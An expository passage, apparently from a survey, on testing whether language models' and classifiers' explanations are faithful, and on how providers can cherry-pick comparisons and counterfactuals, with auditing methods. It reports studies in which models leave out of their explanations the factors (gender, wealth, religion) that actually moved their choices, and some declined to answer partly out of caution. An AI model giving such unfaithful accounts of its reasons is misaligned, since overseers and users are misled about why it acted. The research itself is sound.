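A researcher can check the reasons a chatbot gives for a choice by editing a consideration and seeing whether the choice changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time and never mentioned gender in its explanations. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time.

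Matton and colleagues turned this into a measure of faithfulness. For each consideration in a question, they estimate two quantities:

- **Causal effect:** how far the model's distribution of answers moves when the consideration changes, averaged over the replacement values.
- **Implied effect:** how often the model's explanations indicate that the consideration influenced the answer.

Faithfulness is the correlation between how much each factor affects a model's answers and how often the model cites that factor, so a model scores well if it cites the factors that matter and leaves out those that don't. The test covered three models, all now old, and 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, with 50 answers sampled for each version of a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty was wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the scores are weak evidence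 for ranking the models.

For these questions, they both removed considerations and swapped them between the two people. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with the measurements, and the rich man was checking the oven. The model had to say who was "generally incompetent", and could answer "undetermined":

| Version of the question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
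|---|---|---|---|
| Original | almost always "undetermined" | almost always "undetermined" | almost always "undetermined" |
| Wealth removed | often the man asking for help | often the man asking for help | still "undetermined" |
| Wealth swapped | picks the man asking for help more than twice as often | picks him somewhat more often | no change |

Removing the men's wealth from the question suggests that the two GPT models had declined to answer partly because it was mentioned. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Swapping the men's wealth shows that the models were also more willing to call the man asking for help incompetent if he was rich. Both models left both influences out of their explanations. An auditor who made only one of these changes would have found either excessive caution or a bias against the rich, depending on the change.

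The example of Suzy's coconut cake had the same ambiguity, because whether the theft made her ill depended on what she would have done instead. Averaging over the replacement values gives a single number for wealth, 0.64 for GPT-4o, but doesn't show which influence produced it. For 30 medical exam questions, Matton and colleagues only removed considerations, because they thought altered clinical values would be hard to interpret. In one case, removing the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any consideration, yet Claude never cited it. That result compares an alert patient with one whose mental state is unreported. If the patient had arrived confused instead, the answer might have changed much more, or for a different reason.

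The list of options mattered too. The bake-sale question offered "undetermined", so a model could decline to choose. If it had offered only the two men, removing their wealth couldn't have shown that wealth made the model decline. Matton and colleagues edited the stories but kept the options fixed, so their results don't show how often a missing option hides a reason. Removing an option also differs from ignoring it in the analysis, because removing it changes what the model reads.

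*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for influences that models don't mention. One language model proposes considerations that might affect a decision and writes two versions of each case, one that strengthens the consideration and one that weakens it. The program reports a hidden bias if the decision changes significantly more often in one direction than the other, and if the tested model cites the consideration in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed. The paper tests seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Adding a sentence about a minority religious affiliation raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

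The program tested gender in hiring in six ways. Some swapped pronouns, changed first names (from "Neil" to "Neila", for example) or added phrases such as "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4, four of the six tests showed a hidden preference for women of between 2.8 and 5.1 points. The other two didn't count as hidden biases because the model had cited gender too often. The direction was therefore consistent, but whether the bias counted as hidden depended on how the edit signalled gender. The sizes of the preferences are harder to compare because the program stopped some tests early, once the evidence was strong.

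Arcuschin and colleagues published all six results. A defender of the model could cite only the edits that led it to mention gender, and a critic could cite only the 5.1-point effect.

### What an edit has to beat

A model's answer can change because of an edit's wording rather than its meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it did so 14.1% of the time. The difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the first figure alone would suggest that the model is considerably sensitive to gender.

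One proposal is that researchers should compare each edit with a harmless one that changes about as much text. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B advised whether patients could manage at home. Its advice changed 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% of the time when it altered 60%. A provider can therefore hide a gender effect by comparing a small gender edit with a sweeping paraphrase, and a critic can exaggerate an effect by comparing a large edit with a tiny paraphrase or with no edit at all.

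The choice of comparison changed the conclusions of an audit. Yang and colleagues reran an earlier study of medical advice in which researchers had removed gender, swapped it, or made the patient's language more hesitant or more colourful. They tested each edit on two models and three questions, which gave 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the same question did. Twelve of those 14 effects disappeared when the edit was compared with a paraphrase of matching length. Removing and swapping gender led to the same conclusion in this audit, since neither had a significant effect beyond paraphrasing.

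This doesn't prove that gender had no influence. The study used only 100 cases, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the threshold for detecting an effect too high. The method can detect small biases when there is enough data. Yang and colleagues used biographies from the same collection as Jacovi and colleagues, and found that changing a biography from male to female shifted Qwen3-32B towards "nurse" and away from "professor". The shift was clear in the model's scores, but changing the gender altered the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

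Arcuschin's results are less exposed to this problem. If a model is merely unstable, its decisions should change in both directions about equally often, and the program counts only an excess in one direction. But an edit can still change more than one thing. "Neila" is a woman's name, but it is also rarer than "Neil", and a preference for familiar names would also shift decisions in one direction.

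### Who writes the test questions

Smaller design choices can also determine which reasons a test can find. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two common checks. In one, researchers delete the words a model says mattered and see whether its answer changes. In the other, they ask the model to rewrite the input so its answer would change, then test the rewritten version. The checks can disagree when more than one reason supports the same answer. Suppose a model judges a film review negative because it contains both "dreadful" and "boring". Deleting either word alone may leave the verdict unchanged, but a rewrite that replaces both with praise would reverse it.

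Some tests can't detect whole classes of reasons. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) uses edits that only insert adjectives and adverbs, and acknowledges that they can't reveal dependence on other parts of speech. A model could therefore pass the test even if it responded to the name of an applicant's university.

When a model writes the edit itself, its instructions can affect how faithfully the edit reflects its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models first pick out the words that looked like evidence and then change them. The edits became smaller and closer to what people would have chosen, but less faithful to the models' own decisions. An auditor who judged the edits by how sensible they looked would therefore have preferred the less faithful ones.

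In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) examined the test questions directly. A judge sees a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicts its answer to an altered version, first without the model's explanation and then with it. An informative explanation should improve the second prediction. Hong and Roth altered the questions in several ways, such as by replacing a key term, changing "all" to "some", or adding background facts.

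Explanations helped judges predict answers on average, but the gain varied with the alteration and the judge. A weaker language model acting as judge usually gained most on questions with a replaced term, while a stronger judge gained most reliably on questions with changed quantifiers. The stronger judge gained little on questions with added facts, because it already predicted 62.7% of those answers correctly without an explanation. A developer could therefore make the same explanations look more or less informative by choosing which questions to test them on.

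### Agents that answer "why X instead of F?"

A user may want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how to answer this for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. The designers of these programs write out in advance the goals, the plans for each goal and the conditions under which each plan is available. These form a tree, and the agent acts by working down it.

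In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from a kitchen, which requires a staff card, decent free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. Asked only why it fetched its own card, it gives six factors:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
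- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the agent gives only two reasons, that it had a card and that it preferred to use it. The program drops goals and conditions that lead equally to both actions, and looks for reasons from the point where the two paths diverge. If the alternative is going to the shop, the paths diverge at the first decision, and the same rules bring back all six factors. So the comparison with borrowing hides the agent's preference for the kitchen, even though the shorter answer is true.

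Winikoff's program also guards against convenient foils. If the user doesn't state a foil, the program finds every valid one in the tree and leaves out a factor only if it is irrelevant to all of them. A foil is valid if it could have been the first step down another branch at some choice the agent faced. Valid foils can include options that weren't available, such as going to Ann's office when Ann is out, which is useful because her absence is part of the explanation.

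Winikoff tested the explanations on people, analysing 104 responses about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. But people didn't rate the contrastive explanations as better, and they preferred the full ones in two of the six scenarios. In one of those, the contrastive explanation gave the robot's reason for flipping a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't been thinking about tossing it.

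People in this study trusted the systems more when the explanations gave them less information. There were no awkward reasons to conceal in these agents, and the higher trust may have been deserved. But a provider that wanted to leave out an awkward reason would presumably benefit from the same effect.

### Recovering the options an agent considered

Winikoff can list the foils because a designer wrote the tree. An agent built on a language model usually has no such tree. Its developer can record the tools and options that appear in its prompt, but this record covers perhaps only some of the available alternatives and doesn't show which ones the agent weighed. The agent may discuss alternatives in its written reasoning, but Matton's and Arcuschin's results show that models can leave out considerations that changed their answers, so there is little reason to assume that they mention every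 option.

The model's token scores provide more direct evidence, but they describe tokens rather than plans. Two high-scoring tokens may begin the same action in different words, and a plan that the agent rejected ten steps earlier may not appear at all. Tan and colleagues looked for foils among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, then among those of a stronger model, and then chose one by hand if necessary. In 68% of the agent's failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of long, multi-step tasks, they still couldn't find a token that would have put it back on course. Their requirement was strict, because the foil had to lead to success and agents can also consider bad alternatives. But the result shows that the top of the token list is an unreliable guide to an agent's real alternatives.

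Developers could also run the agent repeatedly from the same point and record what it does. This would find actions it sometimes takes, but not those it considers and always rejects. Winikoff suggests that policy graphs, which summarise an agent's behaviour as situations and the actions it takes in them, might extend contrastive explanations to other kinds of agent. Policy graphs built only from observed behaviour would also miss the actions an agent considers and always rejects.

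For now, only some of the options that a language-model agent considered can be recovered. A developer could recover more by requiring the agent to list its candidate actions before choosing, and saving the list. But this would change how the agent works, and the agent might write the list to suit a decision it was already inclined to make. Even an accurate list would omit options that an earlier filter had removed, as the bank's assistant could remove fund C.

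### Testing deliberate foil choice

In these experiments, no developer deliberately chooses a foil to hide a language model's reason. Jacovi's results show that a developer could hide a classifier's reason this way, and Tan's suggest that there may be less opportunity to do so when all the foils are plausible, but neither shows how often a developer would succeed.

Researchers could test this directly with a language model trained to recommend funds partly for their commission. They would first edit the commissions to confirm that doing so changed the model's recommendations. They would then explain why the model recommended a fund over each of the other funds on the menu, using both token scores and the model's own answers to "why A rather than B?". A developer would pick the alternative that made commission look least important, and the researchers would compare the resulting explanation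 with the explanations for the runner-up and for a random fund.

The researchers should measure how often a convenient foil exists, how much it reduces the apparent role of commission, and whether the resulting explanation is true of that foil. Checking that the explanation is true matters more here than it did for the bank's simple scoring rule, because a language model may generate a made-up reason for the comparison it is given. The researchers would also need to check whether the explanations mislead people. To test the critic's version, they could repeat the experiment with a model whose recommendations don't depend on commission, and have someone pick the foils that make the model look corrupt.

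## Can an auditor tell that the comparisons were hand-picked?

A bank that chose fund B as its foil to hide the commission may send its client the same sentence as a bank whose client had asked about B. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs to know what else the bank could have said. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, by James Hinns and colleagues, studies this problem for explanations such as "if you had earned €10,000 more, we would have approved your loan", and its results apply only partly to foils.

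### Contrasting inputs and contrasting outputs

A counterfactual explanation compares an applicant with an altered version of herself. The contrasting output is fixed (approval rather than refusal), and the provider chooses which inputs to alter (x′ in the counterfactual dependence test). With a foil, the inputs stay the same and the provider chooses which other output (y′) to compare with the actual one.

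Either way, the provider picks one true statement from a list and can withhold the others, or how it chose. Hinns and colleagues' results on incomplete disclosure therefore apply to foils too, but their results on random search apply less well. If a model has 20 inputs that can each take ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible applicants, so most programs try a small number of changes, and two runs may return different explanations. But A has only three alternatives on the bank's menu, and an auditor who has the menu can check them all.

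*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal counterfactual explanation as one that changes the inputs as little as possible, but adds that several different explanations are often more informative. "As little as possible" can mean changing few inputs or changing them by small amounts, so the provider has some choice about which explanation to give.

### A definition of cherry-picking

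For an applicant *x*, suppose that the provider has a set *F* of models and a set 𝒜 of methods for finding explanations. Running every method *A* on every model *f* gives the list of candidates:

E(*x*) = { *A*_f(*x*) : *f* in *F*, *A* in 𝒜 }

If a method involves chance, each random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices) counts as a separate method. A criterion scores every candidate explanation, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first.

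In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Its program finds five altered versions of her that the model would approve:

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Inputs changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
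| e4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the criterion is the fewest changes, e1 comes first, and the bank should tell the applicant that it would have approved a man who earned €3,000 more. The bank is cherry-picking if it instead returns e2 or e3, the only two that leave her gender unchanged.

This definition of cherry-picking ignores motive, unlike the definition of laundering. A bank whose staff returned e2 by mistake would still be cherry-picking. A bank that openly declared its criterion as "the fewest changes among explanations that don't mention gender" would not be, because e2 would then come first (it ties with e3, and ties go to the lower number). Hinns and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that the criterion is sound and that the provider fixed it without regard to the results. They sometimes write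 as if the provider's real criterion counts, but the definition works only with the stated one. Judged by its real criterion, a bank that secretly wants to avoid mentioning gender would not be cherry-picking when it leaves gender out.

### Changing the criterion afterwards

Suppose the bank looks at the five candidates, decides that it would like to return e3, and then announces that its criterion is the shortest distance. To calculate distance, it divides each change in income or age by the range found among the applicant and the five candidates, so that €10,000 counts as 1 and so do five years. A change of gender or job also counts as 1. This gives:

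- e1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044
- e3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Now e3 comes first, and the bank can truthfully say that no other candidate was closer. Hinns and colleagues call it omittance when someone withholds or selectively reports parts of the procedure so that a cherry-picked explanation appears to fit it. The auditor has little reason to object to distance as a criterion, because it is standard and it separates e2, e3 and e4, which tie if one only counts changes.

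The winning margin is small and depends on the scale. If e2 and e5 had described people aged 33 instead of 35, each year would have counted as a third instead of a fifth. The distance to e3 would then have been 1.059, and e1 would have come first again. The bank can therefore change the winner by changing candidates it never intends to report.

A provider can do the same with foils. If the bank's rule is to compare the recommended fund with the runner-up, the bank has to report C. After looking at the results, it could instead announce that it compares the recommended fund with funds that pay the same commission, so that clients can see the effect of suitability on its own. B is the only fund that fits this rule. The rule resembles good experimental practice, which holds everything constant except the factor of interest.

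A critic of the loan model could also take advantage of the list by reporting e5, in which the bank would have approved a man of 35 with a permanent job and an income of €30,000. This is true and sounds like evidence of sex discrimination. But the bank would also have approved a woman with the same age, job and income (e2), so the change of gender in e5 was unnecessary.

### What a small audit misses

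Hinns and colleagues tested a disguised selection on census data. They used DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactual explanations partly at random, and ran it with ten seeds to get ten candidate explanations for each person. A hypothetical provider avoided candidates that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status, but told the auditor it followed an ordinary criterion. The auditor had the model, the code, the seeds and the stated criterion.

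When the provider claimed to return the closest candidate, ten cases were enough to show that the claim was false, because in some of them a closer candidate was available. An auditor checking the same ten cases would have found no violation if the provider had instead claimed to return the candidate with the fewest changes, but in 8 of the first 100 cases another candidate had fewer changes than the one returned.

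The difference comes from ties. Two candidates are rarely at exactly the same distance, but many change the same number of inputs, so the provider can choose one that doesn't mention sex. The auditor could catch this by checking the choice against a stated tie-breaking rule, but here she compared only the number of changes.

If 8% of cases expose the provider, a random sample of ten has about a 43% chance of including none of them. The auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures are more encouraging than the paper's general conclusion that detection is extremely limited in practice, but they hold only if the auditor has the full list of candidates and the provider can't change its criterion once the audit starts. A larger audit also makes omittance harder, since a respectable criterion has to put the preferred explanation first in every audited case.

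### Whether hand-picked explanations look worse

An auditor without the full list might be able to detect hand-picked explanations if they were of lower quality, for instance if they changed more inputs than necessary. To test this, Hinns and colleagues generated explanations for 500 people, once allowing DiCE to change any input and once forbidding it to change sensitive ones. They repeated this with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, which gave 100 pairs of runs. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer inputs on average than the unrestricted one.

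This can happen because DiCE searches by changing one input at random, then two, and so on, until the decision flips. Forbidding some changes can reduce the number of useless ones it tries.

If the restriction had made no difference, the restricted run would have done better in about half of the pairs. It did better less often than that, so the restriction usually made the explanations worse. But a provider hands over only one set of explanations, so the auditor can't compare its scores with the other set's. The results overlapped similarly for distance and for how realistic the altered people were. Switching to another version of DiCE changed these scores more than changing the seed did. Laberge's auditor had a similar problem, since her tests on the scores consistently failed to detect the hand-picked reference cases.

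These tests look for signs of selection in the quality of the explanations. An auditor who can query the model can test more directly whether gender mattered, by changing "male" back to "female" in e1 and checking whether the model still approves the loan. If it doesn't, gender made the difference in that comparison. This wouldn't prove that the bank hid anything on purpose, but the applicant may care more about the model than about the bank's intentions.

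### Three levels of access

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the procedure:

| Level of access | What the auditor has | What she can check | What she can't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedural | The stated models, methods, criterion, code and seeds | Whether the explanation comes first under the stated criterion | Whether the provider tried other things and left them out |
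| Partial procedural | Only some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the procedure could have produced the explanation | Which of the possible runs the provider made |
| Explanation-only | The reported explanations | Whether they conflict with each other or with what the provider says about its model | Which alternatives there were and how the provider chose |

Even an auditor with full access sees only what the provider says it did. With partial access, each missing detail adds to the possibilities she has to consider. If the seeds are missing, for example, she has to allow for every seed the provider might have used.

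Rejected applicants who compare their letters, perhaps with a journalist's help, have access only to the explanations. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) constructed an attack that hides discriminatory features, proving that a single explanation can't stop a remote service from lying about its reasons.

Having many explanations may not help an auditor much. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) concludes that an auditor who sees only decisions and their explanations cannot check explanations of single cases when a model has as many features as modern models typically do. Each explanation describes the model's behaviour only for people very similar to the one who received it, and the auditor is unlikely to have data on anyone that similar. The paper adds that an explanation can be accurate in this sense and still mislead in a targeted way. The bank's comparison with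 fund B, for example, describes the assistant accurately but misleads.

An auditor can sometimes use the letters to expose a false claim about the model. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear scorecard, which adds or subtracts points for each input. It tells a woman she would have got the loan if she had earned more, and a man that he would have got it if he had earned less. A linear scorecard can't add points for higher income for women and subtract them for men, so the bank must have used another model or made up an explanation. Hinns and colleagues prove a general version of this using a measure of how complicated a pattern a family of models can fit. The method works best for simple models, and a careful provider could avoid sending contradictory letters.

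### Refuting and certifying

Hinns and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect cherry-picking if the models, methods and criteria are all unrestricted. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any explanation *e*. If every method is allowed, one of them always returns *e*, whatever the model.
2. Every conceivable explanation is therefore on the list of candidates.
3. To show that the reported explanation was not cherry-picked, the auditor has to rule out a better one anywhere on that list.
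4. With no restriction on the criterion either, there is in general no procedure for doing so.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because its assumptions are so permissive. If any criterion is acceptable, one can choose a criterion that scores the reported explanation 1 and everything else 0. No actual auditor would accept that, but the proof does show that an auditor can't make progress until someone restricts which procedures are acceptable.

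Even with restrictions, refuting an explanation is much easier than certifying it. If the criterion is the fewest changes, the auditor can show that e3 is cherry-picked by pointing to e1, but to show that e1 is not cherry-picked, she has to check it against every other candidate. That takes four comparisons here but could take billions in a realistic case. If she searches for a while and finds nothing better, she knows only that any better explanation is hard to find.

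The provider may already have the refuting example, since its own program may have produced it. This is a reason to put more of the burden of proof on providers. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, support legal proposals that would partly do this by requiring developers of explanation methods to disclose the risks to regulators in advance. At present, they write, people who receive explanations have to judge the quality themselves. They list "cherry-picked" among seven root causes of harm from explanations. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that she needs a higher income, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller, and deliberately doesn't tell her that it would have approved a man.

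### Why a reproducible result can still be hand-picked

Suppose a bank's program produces explanations that mention gender in nine runs out of ten. If the bank tries ten seeds, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one explanation that doesn't mention gender, or 88% with twenty seeds. It can then publish that seed along with all its code. An auditor who reruns the program with that seed will get the same explanation, which confirms that the program can produce it, but she won't find out about the other runs.

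As with attributions, rerunning the program to get a preferred comparison works best on one client at a time. But a bank that had to use the same seed for everyone could still choose its criterion or search method after seeing the results.

A provider can also select the model itself, by training many reasonable models and keeping the one that gives the desired result. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compare this with editing a finished model so that it treats one person differently. An auditor who can only query the model can detect neither the selection nor the edit. If she also has the code and training data, she can detect the edit but not the selection, because the disclosed code does produce the chosen model. When Chou and colleagues trained a large pool of models on criminal records, they could reverse the decision for 38.4% of defendants using models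 whose error was within 1% of the best model's. On census data they could do so for only 4.6% of people. They were selecting decisions rather than explanations, but rerunning the code fails to expose either kind of selection for the same reason. A search plan registered in advance would give the auditor something to compare the chosen model with.

Cryptographic proofs have the same limitation. The system built by Yadav and colleagues can prove that a bank used the same model to make a decision and to explain it, so the bank can't swap in a more presentable model for the explanation. But the proof doesn't reveal which other models or settings the bank tried before committing to its choice.

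### What a provider might be trying to achieve

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways for a provider to get a different explanation without changing the model or its data. It can switch to another explanation method, change the current method's settings, or repeatedly rerun a method that involves randomness. Switching methods is the most conspicuous of the three if the explanation's format changes from one client to the next. Changing the settings may take very little effort. DiCE, for instance, lets the user specify which features an explanation may mention, so a bank can keep gender out of its explanations by removing it from the list.

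The explanation for a decision can depend heavily on the method used to generate it. In one example, three programs explained why a credit model had refused an applicant. One changed only the applicant's other investments, another changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and the third changed all fourteen features, including sex. A bank could use either of the first two to keep sex out of the explanation, and a critic could use the third to bring it in.

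The most studied motive is to avoid liability by making an unfair model look fair. Goethals and colleagues also describe providers that want to promote their beliefs or increase their profits. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that knowing Python would have got them an interview, and show an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation. Some motives may be benign, such as avoiding explanations that reinforce stereotypes, although Goethals and colleagues doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision.

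An auditor who looks only for missing references to gender would overlook some hand-picked comparisons. For example, a bank might advise applicants it likes to ask for a slightly smaller loan, and tell the others to double their income. It could do this even if its model were fair and every letter it sent were true. To notice the pattern, the auditor would have to compare how demanding the advice was for each group.

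### Looking for a pattern across cases

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, propose a test for explanations that someone found by searching through models. A reviewer with access to the raw data trains many plausible models, calculates each model's explanation, and checks where the reported explanation falls in that distribution. If it is far out in a tail, someone may have searched for it.

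The test works better for some datasets than for others. Sharma and colleagues took the most important feature in a baseline model and looked for more accurate models in which it fell out of the top three. In about a third of their 23 datasets they found none within an hour, so an explanation that demoted the feature would have looked suspicious. In roughly another third, nearly every more accurate model demoted it, so such an explanation would have looked normal even if the provider had searched for it. The reviewer's models may also differ from those a reasonable analyst would have tried.

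A menu of funds avoids that last difficulty because the auditor can list all the foils instead of sampling them. For the first client, the bank reported the foil against which commission contributed least to A's lead, but a random pick would do the same one time in three. If the bank did this for ten clients with three possible foils each, the probability of doing so by chance would be about 1 in 59,000. A critic who always reported the foil against which commission contributed most would leave the opposite pattern.

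Such a pattern would show that the bank had not picked its foils at random. The bank could reply that it always compares funds with similar commissions to isolate suitability. The auditor would then have to judge whether comparisons chosen that way answer the clients' question, which statistics can't settle. She would also need the menus as they stood when the assistant made its recommendations, since a bank that controls the records could leave out fund C.

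Nobody seems to know how common any of this is. Sharma and colleagues give no evidence that anyone has searched for explanations this way outside an experiment, and Martens and colleagues call for research on how often each of their seven causes occurs.

### Leaving the provider less to choose

Since detection is so unreliable, Hinns and colleagues recommend reducing the number of choices that a provider can make out of sight. They suggest that:

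- Developers of explanation programs let users control every random seed.
- Providers disclose all settings and seeds, and how much computation they used. They should count this in steps rather than minutes, because a faster computer can try more candidates in a minute.
- Auditors rerun the stated procedure and check whether other seeds and settings give different results.
- Regulators agree on standard criteria, methods and reporting rules for each field, such as banking.

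Where randomness is unavoidable, they want a policy to determine the random seeds, for instance by naming them beforehand or combining the results of several. Goethals and colleagues likewise call for common standards and independent audits. Until those exist, they would require providers to disclose their methods and settings, though they admit this would leave some room for manipulation.

A standard for foils would have to specify how the provider draws up the menu of alternatives and which one it reports. Much would depend on who wrote the standard. If the banking industry agreed to always compare funds that pay the same commission, every bank could report fund B without cherry-picking under the definition used by Hinns and colleagues.

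## Does reporting many comparisons solve the problem?

A bank that must compare fund A with every other fund on its menu can't pick a convenient foil or leave out C. This remedy works completely for the assistant described so far, which only adds up points.

### When the comparisons add up

The contributions to A's lead over B and to B's lead over C sum to the contributions to A's lead over C:

| Comparison | Fit | Commission | Lead |
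|---|---|---|---|
| A rather than B | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| B rather than C | −5 | +4 | −1 |
| Sum of these two | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| A rather than C, calculated directly | −2 | +4 | +2 |

This happens because each contribution is a weighted difference between two scores, and the score of the middle fund cancels out:

*w*(*a* − *b*) + *w*(*b* − *c*) = *w*(*a* − *c*)

If the bank reports how A compares with B, C and D, an auditor can work out the other three pairs herself. To compare D with C, she subtracts the contributions for "A rather than D" from those for "A rather than C" and gets −3 for fit and +2 for commission. On a menu of 40 funds, 39 comparisons would give her all 780 pairs. The comparison of A with C also shows her that commission changed the recommendation.

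### When considerations interact

Suppose the bank now counts commission only for funds with at least 5 points for fit. B's total falls from 8 to 3, the other totals stay the same, and the assistant still recommends A. We can divide the leads using the Shapley method, which switches one consideration at a time and averages over both orders.

In going from C to B, for example, switching commission first adds 4 points. Lowering fit from 8 to 3 then removes 10, because the fund loses 5 points for fit and its 5 points of commission stop counting. If fit switches first, the fund loses 6 points, and the higher commission then adds nothing. The averages are −8 for fit and +2 for commission:

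| Comparison | Fit | Commission | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rather than B | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| B rather than C | −8 | +2 | −6 |
| Sum of these two | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| A rather than C, calculated directly | −2 | +4 | +2 |

The leads still add up across comparisons, but the contributions of individual factors don't. An auditor who combined the comparison of A with B and the comparison of B with C would think that fit had played no part in A's lead over C, and would see only half of commission's contribution. She therefore can't fill in missing comparisons from the ones she has. With a full set of comparisons with A, she would still see the 4 points that commission contributed to A's lead over C, so the full set is still much better than the comparison with B alone.

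### What a complete list can recover

A different result holds even when considerations interact. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, work with sets of features instead of points. They connect two kinds of set:

- A **sufficient reason** is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are.
- A **contrastive explanation** is a set of facts that could produce a different decision if they were allowed to change while the rest stayed fixed.

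Both must be minimal, meaning that no fact in the set is superfluous.

The paper's example is a program that predicts whether someone will read or skip a book. It predicts "read" if the book is short and either starts a new thread or has an author the person knows. It is also told whether the person reads at home or at work, but doesn't use this information. If a short book starts a new thread and has a known author, there are two ways to change the prediction: make the book long, or change both the thread and the author. The contrastive explanations are therefore {length} and {thread, author}.

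A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. Any sufficient reason must be a hitting set of the contrastive explanations, because if it missed one, all the facts in that explanation could change and the prediction could flip. The minimal hitting sets here are {length, thread} and {length, author}, and these are exactly the sufficient reasons. The book is short and starts a new thread, or it is short and by a known author. Ignatiev and colleagues list only the first of these for this book, but their decision rule makes the second sufficient too. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of the two sufficient reasons are the contrastive explanations, {length} and {thread, author}.

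The complete list of contrastive explanations therefore recovers every sufficient reason, but a partial list may not. If a provider reports only that a longer book would have been skipped, a reader may conclude that being short was enough. But the program predicts that people will skip a short follow-up by an unknown author. A provider could hide a preference for known authors this way. A critic could report only {thread, author}, which would suggest that a known author was enough, although the program predicts "skip" for any long book.

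A complete list also shows which facts played no part. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. The place where the person reads appears in no contrastive explanation, so it is not part of any sufficient reason either.

The result is about why the program made this decision rather than any other, so it doesn't apply to a list made for one named foil unless that foil is the only alternative, as when the program can only choose "read" or "skip". If the bank listed only the changes that would have led its assistant to recommend fund C, an auditor would be missing the changes that would have led to B or D. She would need the lists for all three funds, which she could merge before dropping any set of changes that contains a smaller listed set.

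### How long the list can get

Suppose a decision has 20 contrastive explanations, each a pair of facts, and no fact appears in more than one pair. Each sufficient reason contains one fact from every pair, so there are 2²⁰ sufficient reasons, or just over a million. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) points out that a few contrastive explanations can correspond to a huge number of sufficient reasons, and vice versa.

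How hard it is to list all the contrastive explanations depends on the model. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a computer can do this for a decision tree in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the tree. Finding the smallest hitting set is hard in general, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice.

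Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation of both kinds for every case in six datasets, using models made of many small decision trees. The average number of contrastive explanations per case ranged from 2.0 for a set of loans to 66.8 for a set of German credit records, and the average computing time ranged from about 0.1 to 17 seconds. An auditor could easily process 67 explanations with a computer, but few loan applicants would want to read that many.

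A long list can reveal what a short summary misses. In another experiment, the researchers examined a model that distinguished real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. A standard attribution method highlighted pixels all over the image, including some at the edges, without showing why they mattered. The researchers then mapped every pixel that could flip the model's answer on its own, and many were at the edges. The fakes often had a few grey pixels there and the real digits seldom did, so the model was relying on a flaw in the fakes.

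### Padding the average

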